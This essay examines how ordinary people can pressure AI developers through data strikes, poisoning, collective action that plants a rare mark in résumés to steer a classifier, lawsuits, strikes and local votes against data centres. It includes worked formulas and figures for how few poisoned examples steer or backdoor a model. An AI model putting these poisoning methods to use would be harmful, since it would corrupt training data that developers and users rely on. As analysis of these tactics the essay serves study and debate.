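MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) describes a woman who gave up five technology giants for six weeks. She was miserable, and the companies didn't notice. In a data strike, many users withdraw their data together to put pressure on a company that might not notice one person leaving.

Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, distinguish a data strike from a boycott, in which people stop using a service. Data strikers can keep buying from an online shop but browse privately and leave no ratings, which makes striking easier than boycotting for people who can't afford to shop elsewhere.

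Researchers simulated strikes against recommender systems, which suggest films or products. The strikers deleted their data and used the system as guests, and the researchers retrained it on the remaining data. To compare strikes with boycotts, they used a measure called surfaced hits, roughly the number of good suggestions that reach users. In an invented example, 100 users each get 5 good suggestions, 500 in total. Thirty go on strike and, as guests, get only 3 each. The other 70 get 4.8 each, because the system has less data to learn from. The total falls to 426. If the 30 had boycotted the service and stopped using it altogether, the total would have fallen to 336.

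In this example, 74 suggestions are lost, 60 of them by the strikers. Vincent and colleagues say in their later paper on data leverage that a strike will almost always affect the strikers most.

In the simulations, a strike by roughly 30% to 50% of users pushed accuracy back to the level of the best systems of 1999. For Netflix, 30% of users would be about 55 million people, according to Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike*. Surveys cited in *Data Strikes* found that 28% to 35% of consumers in Europe and the United States had ever boycotted or bought a product for political reasons. A strike would need about the same share of one company's users to act at the same time.

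The effect of a strike also depends on who takes part. The researchers compared random groups with groups whose members shared a trait, such as being women or fans of documentaries. If documentary fans strike together, the system loses the ratings it would use to make recommendations to other documentary fans. The paper reports that strikes can be especially effective against small recommenders and in particular product areas. An organiser with a few thousand supporters would probably do better to recruit from one niche, or among the heaviest users, than across the whole service.

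Small strikes do little because each addition to a dataset improves a model less as the dataset grows. Losing ten million ratings barely affects a company that has a billion, but a new company with none would gain a great deal from them. Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?*, therefore simulated users giving copies of their data to a small competitor, using two recommendation tasks and two classification tasks. When 20% of users took part, the competitor got at least 80% of the way to the best possible performance on all four tasks, and in some cases 5% of users got it halfway.

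The same result is discouraging for strikers. Vincent and Hecht treat a small company with 20% of the data as equivalent to a large one that has lost 80%. So even if 80% of its users deleted their data, the large company would keep most of the data's benefit, at least for the users who stayed. The 2019 result looks better for strikers partly because it also counts the poor suggestions that the strikers themselves receive.

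Giving data to a competitor also has limits. The competitor still needs money and customers, and people's data often reveals something about their friends or relatives, who haven't agreed to share it.

Users can also supply false data, for example by playing music they dislike. If the company finds and deletes the false data, the effect is the same as that of a strike. A group could also offer to identify its false data in return for a concession, though it would have to bargain before the company found the data by itself.

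Deleting old data works only if the company also retrains or deletes the models trained on it. Vincent and colleagues cite a 2021 precedent in which the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete customers' photographs and the face recognition models it had built from them.

### How a small group can steer a model

A group needs far fewer people if it only wants a model to respond in a chosen way to one unusual feature of its input. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) calculated how few in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*. Suppose a fraction α of the freelancers on a job platform form a group. Each member adds the same odd mark to her résumé and gets the platform to record her under the same label, such as "database administrator". The platform then trains a classifier on everybody's résumés. The group's success, S(α), is the chance that an ordinary résumé would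 get that label if somebody added the mark to it.

Hardt and colleagues corrected part of their analysis in 2024. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, give the guarantee as

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) · ξ · ((1 − ε)Δ + ε) / (1 − 2ε).

- ξ is the share of ordinary résumés that already carry the mark.
- Δ measures how strongly the ordinary data favours some other label. For each résumé with the mark, take the probability of its likeliest label and subtract the probability of the group's label. Δ is the largest such gap.
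- ε measures how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one. It is 0 for a perfect classifier.

Suppose half a percent of freelancers join, so α = 0.005 and (1 − α)/α = 199. One ordinary résumé in a thousand already has the mark (ξ = 0.001), Δ is 0.6 and ε is 0.05. The last fraction is then (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05) / 0.9 ≈ 0.689, and

S(α) ≥ 1 − 199 × 0.001 × 0.689 ≈ 0.86.

At least 86% of marked résumés would get the label, even though the group supplied only one résumé in 200. If the mark were ten times as common, the formula would give a negative number, which guarantees nothing, and the group would need about 4.8% of freelancers to get back to 86%. The rarity of the mark therefore matters most. A smaller ε also raises the guarantee, so a more accurate classifier is easier to steer.

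Hardt and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 real résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained a small language model on 25,000 of them to predict up to ten computing skills. The group marked its résumés with a rarely used dash after every twentieth word. When it could change both text and label, it controlled the prediction almost perfectly with fewer than 125 résumés, under 0.5% of the training data. The spacing of the dashes hardly mattered, and longer training made the group more successful, as the theory predicted.

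Freelancers can easily add a dash, but they often can't choose their label. If members can change only the text, the group has to rely on people who already have the label it wants. In that version of the test, the group needed about 10% of the résumés with the label, or 1% of all the data for database administrators, 2% for web developers and 5% for software developers. The model then reliably included the label among its predictions but didn't reliably rank it first.

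The table compares these results with the earlier simulations.

| What the group does | Share taking part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraws its data | 30% to 50% of users | Recommendations about as accurate as in 1999 |
| Gives its data to a competitor | 20% of users | Competitor gets at least 80% of the way to the best performance |
| Plants a mark and changes the label | Under 0.5% of résumés | Near-perfect control over marked résumés |
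| Plants a mark only | 1% to 5% of résumés | Label appears, but not always first |

Steering takes so few people, and the backdoor in the 250-document study took so few documents, because almost nothing else in the data contradicts the mark. False data meant to make a model worse in general can still do some harm, but much less per participant.

Steering also puts less pressure on the company. A classifier that reacts to an odd dash still works for everyone else, so the company loses little and may never notice. That works for freelancers who want a better label, but not for people who want the company to change its privacy policy. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similar case in which fans add a song to their playlists so that a large music recommender suggests it more often. In the tests, the fans' own recommendations were as good as before. In an optimistic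 scenario where the fans had spotted a rising artist early, the service improved.

### Mistakes, rival groups and developers who respond

Hardt and colleagues assumed that every member follows the instructions. Karan and colleagues repeated the résumé test with members who made mistakes, such as using another symbol or putting the right one in arbitrary places. In some versions, success fell from nearly 100% to just under 60%. A group with 0.25% of the data and mistakes in 10% of its résumés did better than one with 0.5% and mistakes in 40%, even though the larger group had more correct résumés (0.30% of the data against 0.225%). The mistakes apparently did active harm. Their extended formula suggests that this can happen when a member combines the right symbol with the wrong label, which teaches the model the opposite of what the group wants, whereas using the wrong symbol merely fails to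 help.

Other groups can do the same damage unintentionally. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found that a group's success could fall from nearly 100% when it acted alone to nearly 25% when a second group was active, though groups sometimes helped each other by accident. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extended the theory to any number of groups, with the outcome depending on their sizes and how well their aims agree. Because real groups seldom know much about each other, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, derived guarantees that a group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others' sizes and plans.

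A developer can unintentionally weaken a group's influence on a model by training it with differential privacy, which limits how much the model can reveal about any one person. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) examines this effect. During training, each example pushes the model's internal numbers in some direction, and differential privacy caps the size of each push and adds random noise to the total. A group works by having many examples push the same way, so the cap and the noise both reduce its influence, and stronger privacy reduces it more. A larger group can partly make up for this. The noise also makes the model less accurate, which is a drawback for the company. Users who demand better privacy may be asking for a method that makes it harder for them to act together.

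A developer who knows about the group can simply delete its mark, which is easy to find because it works best when nobody else uses it. The theory assumes that the company trains on the data as it arrives, but a company could easily defeat the dash by stripping unusual symbols from résumés. The company may also never train on the group's data. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) makes this point and proposes that users work together to change what they enter into the finished model.

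### Why people don't join

The economist Mancur Olson argued that groups often fail to act even when all their members would gain, because each member can benefit without helping. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024), a study of music and celebrity fans, calls this the free-rider problem and starts from it.

Hardt and colleagues put the problem into a short formula. Suppose joining costs c, a member gains S(α), and someone who stays out still gets a share γ of that gain. Joining pays if S(α) − c > γS(α), which means

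S(α) > c / (1 − γ).

If the burden of joining is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, joining is worthwhile once the group's success exceeds 0.4. More people then have a reason to join, and the group can grow by itself. A union or another backer could pay the early members until success reaches that level. But if outsiders get 90% of the benefit, joining is never worthwhile, because success would have to exceed 2 and its maximum is 1.

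A data strike gives people even less reason to join. If strikers win a better privacy policy, it covers every user, so γ is 1 and a selfish person never joins, however little effort it takes. The strikers also put up with worse recommendations in the meantime. A secret mark on a résumé gives people more reason to join, because only those who know about it can use it. But an organiser can hardly recruit thousands of freelancers and keep the mark secret, and anyone who hears about it later can add it without having helped.

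People don't always calculate like this, and fans may be the best example. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* describes large, organised fan campaigns to influence what platforms recommend. It draws on the idea that taking part can become part of someone's identity, often with encouragement from experienced members and opinion leaders. Even so, Karan and colleagues note that organisers have to teach people what to do and cope with different devices. It's also probably easier to get people to play a song they love than to stop using something they like.

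### Campaigns so far

Forum users have staged some of the clearest protests. *Why Facebook users’ “strikes” don’t work (and how can we fix them)?* (casilli.fr, 2018) describes a 2009 strike by users of the Spanish social network Tuenti over its terms of service, and a 2015 protest in which Reddit users disrupted the site in support of a dismissed employee. Vincent and colleagues add that Reddit moderators have shut down their own communities in protest, and that many unhappy users moved to rival sites in 2015. These actions took away pages and conversations that other people wanted to read, and any loss of training data was a side effect.

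Drivers have a more direct interest in what an algorithm decides. Vincent and colleagues mention Uber and Lyft drivers who gave false information about their availability, a small case of steering. *Data Strikes Against Data Coloniality* (Dutra and Pereira, 2024) treats the "breque dos apps", a stoppage by Brazilian delivery workers, as a data strike. But couriers who stop working also stop delivering food, which surely hurts the company sooner than the missing data does. *Contesting Algorithmic Systems*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, suggests that gig workers could divide into groups and take turns, which involves their labour at least as much as their data.

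Campaigns to steer a single answer have been the most successful. Vincent and colleagues describe people who worked together to attach sexually explicit Google results to the name of Rick Santorum, a former US senator, and others who organised fake reviews to promote products. Both examples fit the theory, since a small group was promoting one narrow association. The fake reviews also show that sellers can use the method as easily as protesters.

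Nobody appears to have documented a large company giving in to demands because a data strike made its model worse. Organisers would need millions of people to accept a worse service for an uncertain reward, and they might be putting pressure on the wrong company. AI developers often buy data from the platforms that hold it, so a forum user who deletes her posts is mainly in dispute with the forum. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) examined 73 data deals, only six of which mentioned sharing revenue with contributors.

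## Whether ordinary people gain bargaining power over advanced AI

Bargaining power is the ability to make someone worse off, or to stop doing so, depending on what they do. Tenants have it if they can withhold rent until the landlord fixes the boiler. Smashing the landlord's window gives them none, because the window stays broken whether or not the boiler is fixed, although threatening to smash another might help. Many of the tools people use against AI also do damage that can't be undone in return for a concession. Once a crawler has copied a poisoned picture, the artist can't take the poison back, even if the company starts paying for licences the next day.

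### When a developer would pay

Nightshade's developers expect companies to buy licences once scraped pictures become expensive enough to use. Write P for the price of a licence, C for the cost of cleaning scraped material, q for the chance that something harmful gets through anyway, and D for the damage it would then do. A licence is cheaper than scraping if

P < C + qD.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a group of artists offers a million pictures at 50 cents each, or $500,000. A company could scrape them instead. Building a detector for poisoned pictures costs $100,000, and running it on a million pictures costs $100. A 2% chance that poison gets through and does $5 million of damage adds an expected $100,000. The expected cost of scraping is $200,100, so the company scrapes. To make a sale, the artists would have to cut their price to 20 cents or raise the chance of damage to 8%.

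Even 20 cents a picture is too high an estimate. A company that scrapes other people's pictures needs the detector anyway, so a licence from this one group saves it only the $100 of running costs and the $100,000 of expected damage. It would pay at most about 10 cents a picture. The company could also leave the pictures out, so if another million pictures would add only $30,000 to the value of the model, it won't pay more than 3 cents each, however dangerous the poison is.

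Sellers have more bargaining power when their material is hard to replace and hard to check. A publisher of specialist engineering manuals, for example, is in a much better position than an illustrator who draws dogs.

### Five premises

A single sale of pictures wouldn't give the public much influence over advanced AI. The broader argument rests on five premises:

1. Developers need something that ordinary people supply.
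2. People can spoil or withhold it more cheaply than developers can repair or replace it.
3. People can stop when developers meet their demands.
4. Enough people can coordinate to make the cost matter.
5. The need lasts as AI advances.

Developers need text, pictures and code that people made, but seldom any one person's. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses bargaining theory to show that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group ends up no better off than it would be without a deal, however badly the AI needs the input. Two photographers with similar pictures of the same harbour will undercut each other until the price is barely worth accepting. A supplier keeps its bargaining power only if nobody can undercut it, for instance because it owns the only copy or belongs to a coalition that controls the whole supply.

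Whether spoiling data costs less than repairing it depends on the data. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could have poisoned 40,000 captioned pictures, 0.01% of a collection of 400 million, for about $60. If the poison came from a known tool, a detector like LightShed could probably remove most of it very cheaply too. Plausible false text costs more to clean up, but a company has no reason to spend anything until the text does measurable harm, and nobody has shown that Poison Fountain's text has done any.

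Poisoning is the hardest of these tactics to stop on demand. Withheld data is easy to release, and a site owner can switch off a tarpit in a minute, but poisoned files stay in old archives, and the people who planted them mostly don't know each other. A group could offer to identify its own bad files, but not anybody else's. Poison Fountain's developer could at least stop supplying new text, but the project's stated aim is damage, and it's hard to see what a company could offer in return.

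Openly threatening to degrade an AI system also carries legal risk. American computer-misuse law makes it a separate offence to extort money by threatening to damage a computer. A group that offered to stop poisoning a company's data in return for a fee could come close to committing that offence. By contrast, the law in most democracies protects a union that threatens to strike for better pay.

Coordination is weak as well. Only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions Zhang and colleagues found in Reddit communities devoted to the conflict over AI involved data poisoning. Much of the anger in these communities targets other users, who have nothing to concede. In the pro-AI communities, 67.2% of toxic posts attacked people who oppose AI. Data strikes also face the free-rider problem.

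### Will developers go on needing people's data?

Companies already have enormous amounts of data, and nobody can withdraw the copies. So people can bargain only over data they haven't produced yet, and developers have several ways to reduce their need for it.

AI developers can buy data from institutions. *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) describes AI companies securing high-quality data through exclusive contracts. In 2025 Amazon agreed to license articles from The New York Times, reportedly for $20 million to $25 million a year. Deals like this show that developers will pay for some material, but the money goes to whoever owns the archive. These deals also make it easier for developers to do without unlicensed pages.

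Developers can also train models on text written by a model, usually called synthetic data. The Chinese company Moonshot reported in 2025 that training a model once on ten machine-written rewordings of a text taught it more facts than training it ten times on the original. Rewording helps a model learn more from each human text, but the facts still have to come from the original. False claims can also survive the process, as Graf and colleagues found with planted ones.

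A third method is training by trial and reward. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. In January 2025 another Chinese company, DeepSeek, reported training a model this way without any human-written solutions. The model's score on a hard American mathematics exam for school pupils rose from 15.6% to 71%. It had already learned from trillions of words of ordinary text, so it still depended on people's writing, but mostly on writing already in the collection. False web pages can't easily corrupt this later stage, because a program checks the answers. The method works less well for questions that no program can settle, such as whether a poem is moving.

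AI that does AI research could further reduce the need for data by finding ways to learn more from less. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system, in which language models propose programs and software tests them, had sped up one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models, cutting training time by 1%. That is a small gain, from an early system. Mohseni reports using Anthropic's Claude to help with the literature review, mathematics and prose of the paper on whether AI will keep needing people.

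The need for current information looks more durable. Even a very capable model can't work out from old text who won yesterday's election or whether a harbour has silted up since last spring. Somebody has to go and look, or let a machine do it. That gives reporters, local officials and people with access to the places involved some continuing value. But a camera or drone can do part of the looking, and a chatbot can usually get the same fact from several sources, so any one source has little bargaining power.

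AI companies also need electricity, land and customers. Customers can put pressure on a company by cancelling their subscriptions, and can easily lift it by renewing them after a concession. This pressure depends on people having money to spend, which for most of them means having a job.

### If people are no longer needed

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people influence society largely because it needs their participation. People steer economies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because economies and governments can't function without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of economic output goes to paying for labour. A company that wants to sell coffee has to make coffee that people like and pay people to grow and serve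 it.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government that lives on taxes from AI companies to today's oil states, which need little tax from their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A strike by workers whom nobody needs would cost their employer nothing. Better surveillance could also let a government stop a protest before it started.

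People can lose bargaining power without an AI seizing power. Companies replace staff with AI because their competitors do, and governments automate because their rivals might. Kulveit and colleagues add that fixing one part of the problem can weaken another. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost a job, citizens come to depend on it as it stops needing them.

Mohseni turns a similar idea into a formula. Write θ for the AI's independence, the fraction of its output that it could still produce without people. Write γ for the cost that people can impose if bargaining fails, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the world's resources and people's full cooperation. And write x for the share of resources people need in order to be as well off as before AI. If the AI doesn't care about people, a deal that it prefers to no deal can leave them better off than before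 only if

x < (1 − θ) + γ.

Suppose AI makes the resources people hold five times as productive. In Mohseni's model, people then need one fifth of all resources, so x = 0.2. If the AI is 90% independent and people can impose a cost of γ = 0.15, the right-hand side is 0.25 and the condition holds. If the AI then becomes ten times as productive while the cost people can impose stays the same in absolute terms, γ falls to 0.015, the right-hand side falls to 0.115, and no such deal is possible.

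Withheld data would count towards the first term and poisoning towards the second. A group that can do $10 million of damage is a nuisance to a company with $1 billion of revenue, but hardly matters to one with $100 billion. Mohseni's model treats people and AI systems as two parties. If AI remains a tool, the second party is the people who control it, and the rest of the public depends on how much those people care about them.

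Mohseni assumes, without trying to prove it, that AI will become less dependent on people. That dependence might not end if new jobs that only people can do keep appearing.

### The critics of gradual disempowerment

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, accepts that people may stop earning wages but doubts that humanity as a whole would lose control. Some people would still own shares and land, and if AI systems earn no wages, all the income goes to owners. If the systems did earn wages, governments could tax them. The author also questions why the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they lost power themselves, when they could get honest advice from the best AI in the world. The author guesses that a complete loss of human power while AI does what its makers intend is about ten times less likely than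 extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims.

This is a good objection to the claim that everybody loses power, but it is little comfort to people who own no shares. An illustrator or a lorry driver loses influence whether it passes to machines or to a few hundred rich people. Holding an office doesn't guarantee real power either. British ministers, for example, do a great deal in the King's name without asking him to decide anything.

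Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism of the theory, that it treats people as onlookers. Technological change has repeatedly produced organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812 to the farm workers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička sees hunger strikes, union campaigns and data poisoning as early signs of similar resistance, and notes that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise. This makes it less likely that people will gradually lose power without resisting. The resistance could still fail, however, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.

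According to the legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026), people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect voting to survive, but fear it will matter less once politicians rely on AI to write laws and the state no longer needs its citizens' work. If they are right, voting matters most now, while governments still need taxpayers and soldiers.

### Sabotage as a safeguard

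Some people want to corrupt AI's data to prevent a catastrophe rather than to gain bargaining power. *Mess AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that campaigns to pause AI are failing because they need almost everyone to agree, whereas anyone can corrupt data alone. It predicts that bad data would do little harm to ordinary chatbots but would make AI unreliable on very long tasks, and so block superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

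Rare mistakes are more likely to affect long tasks. If a model goes wrong once in a million steps, a chatbot that takes 100 steps per answer goes wrong in about one of every 10,000 answers. An agent that takes a million steps has about a 63% chance of going wrong at least once. But one mistake doesn't necessarily ruin the task, because an agent can test its work and try again. Companies that want to sell agents will also measure these failures and train against them.

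*Mess AI* raises several serious objections to its own plan. Corrupted data would make the record of what people want less clear, which could make a future AI harder to align. Nobody could call the campaign off, even if most participants came to think it was a mistake. The campaign might also do little against a superintelligence that wasn't built from a language model. The essay concludes that the plan is "not a very good idea" but that there is no better one.

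*Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026), a paper on disguising the style of a text, makes a milder case for data poisoning. It describes the practice as an approximate response to unequal ownership of data, exploitation and privacy violations, and says it argues for "a state of mind, not vigilantism". That explains why people might feel entitled to poison data, but gives no reason to expect that doing so will make AI safer.

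*Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tests what happens when AI systems that carry out scientific research pick up corrupted datasets. The paper says that the researchers don't advocate this kind of poisoning "under any circumstances", and warns that someone could use the method to produce scientific fraud on a large scale. The researchers kept their poisoned data off the public internet. Their concern also applies to well-meant sabotage, because a false dataset can mislead a medical study whatever its creator intended.

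Opponents of sabotage have the better argument on this point, because sabotage might delay a careless developer a little but also damages the data that more careful developers need. Supporters are more convincing when they say that people shouldn't give up every means of applying pressure. Mohseni recommends preserving that ability, since it is the only leverage left once AI no longer depends on people. Control over chips or electricity fits this recommendation much better than poisoned web pages do, because whoever cuts off the supply can also restore it. But most people don't have that control, so it would give power to those who do.

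### Lawsuits and collective licences

People have older ways of putting pressure on companies, and several have already produced concessions from AI developers or from firms that use AI.

| Means of pressure | Can people lift the cost? | Who has to act together | A result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Hardly, after crawlers have copied it | Many people who don't know each other | No documented concession |
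| Data strike | Yes | A large share of a service's users | No documented concession over a weakened model |
| Copyright lawsuit | Yes, by settling | A few claimants and their lawyers | A $1.5 billion settlement |
| Labour strike | Yes, by returning to work | The members of a union | Limits on AI in film and television writing |
| Local vote | Yes, by voting again | A majority of one town's voters | Bans and limits on data centres |

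In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The risk of such a lawsuit raises the expected cost of scraping relative to licensing. A 10% chance of paying $3,000 for a book would add $300, far more than the few cents that poison might add for a picture. But the judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the settlement compensated authors for the piracy and didn't give them a veto over training.

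Copyright does nothing for someone whose only contribution is clicks, and one illustrator can seldom afford to sue a large company. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users form organisations to negotiate over their data together. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition drives its price towards zero unless something restricts the supply. Vincent and colleagues expect AI to make this worse, because a model can extract the useful content from a text without reproducing the parts that copyright protects. Most of the value would then go to the few companies rich enough to exploit everyone else's information.

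A collective licence would keep the two photographers from undercutting each other. It could cover both payment and limits on what a company does with the data. Competitors who agree on prices may break antitrust law, so Vincent and colleagues ask governments to clarify when such groups are allowed or to exempt them. A group would also need members whose material is hard to replace, and some way to stop companies from taking it without permission.

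That last condition is hard to meet. Macpherson and Tumadóttir cite a report that 30% of all web scraping violates instructions in robots.txt. They also warn that if owners restrict access to their pages and only large AI companies can afford licences, libraries, researchers and small developers will lose access to material that used to be free.

### Strikes

American screenwriters used their bargaining power to win limits on AI in their 2023 strike. Their union's agreement bars studios from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay and from making writers use AI, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026). Actors won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of themselves. The writers had leverage because the studios needed scripts, the union could speak for its members, and the writers could return to work as soon as there was a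 deal. The agreement left open whether studios may train models on writers' work, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

Workers keep their bargaining power only as long as employers need them, as Kulveit and colleagues argue about unions in general. A studio that could get a good script from a model would have much less to fear from a strike.

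Employees of AI companies may have more influence over AI than anyone else outside management and government, but the concessions they win can also be withdrawn. After staff protests in 2018, Google said it wouldn't renew a military AI contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, a case included in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026). Google dropped the pledge in February 2025. Similarly, in Mohseni's model, a party that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* also describes a later contract that bars the companies involved from halting their services because of a boycott. A concession is therefore safer in a law or a binding contract than in a company's statement of principles.

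### The votes on data centres

Although AI companies can copy a picture from anywhere, they have to build data centres in places where people can vote. On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters backed restrictions or bans in all but one, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Urbana and several other places banned all data centres.

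*Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) lists Ohio measures that passed with more than 70% of the vote. It also reports that a network of groups funded partly by AI investors spent millions of dollars on the elections with little success.

Opponents had been delaying projects for months before the vote. Stan's *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (2026) reports that local groups blocked or delayed those projects in the first three months of the year. The number of groups had doubled to 833. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) puts the second-quarter total at 45 projects worth $68 billion. The dollar figures are the value of the projects, not the companies' losses, and a delayed data centre may still open.

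Local votes fit most of the five premises well. A town can lift its ban if a company offers better terms, and the organisers need to persuade only a majority of their neighbours. Campaigners also share what they have learned. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* describes how people opposing a $1.5 billion project in Peculiar, Missouri, got help and campaign materials from a woman in Indiana who had successfully opposed a similar one. More capable AI will probably need more electricity and buildings for some time, so companies may well need these for longer than they need any individual's photos.

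A town's bargaining power is limited because a company can build its data centre in the next town. Towns that compete for jobs and tax revenue are in the same position as the two photographers, and one that refuses may send the project to a poorer neighbour. Statewide rules would make that harder, though companies could still build in another state or abroad. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for a pause on new data centres, according to Ruddock.

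Amazon, Google and Meta have pledged billions of dollars to the communities that host their data centres, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Data Center Pledges Leave Grid-Cost Dispute Unresolved* (October 2026). The companies may have had other reasons, but the pledges look more like a response to public pressure than any result of data poisoning does. But anger over utility bills and pollution drove many of the local votes against data centres, according to Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). A company that paid for new power lines and cleaner generators might satisfy many of these voters and still train the same models.
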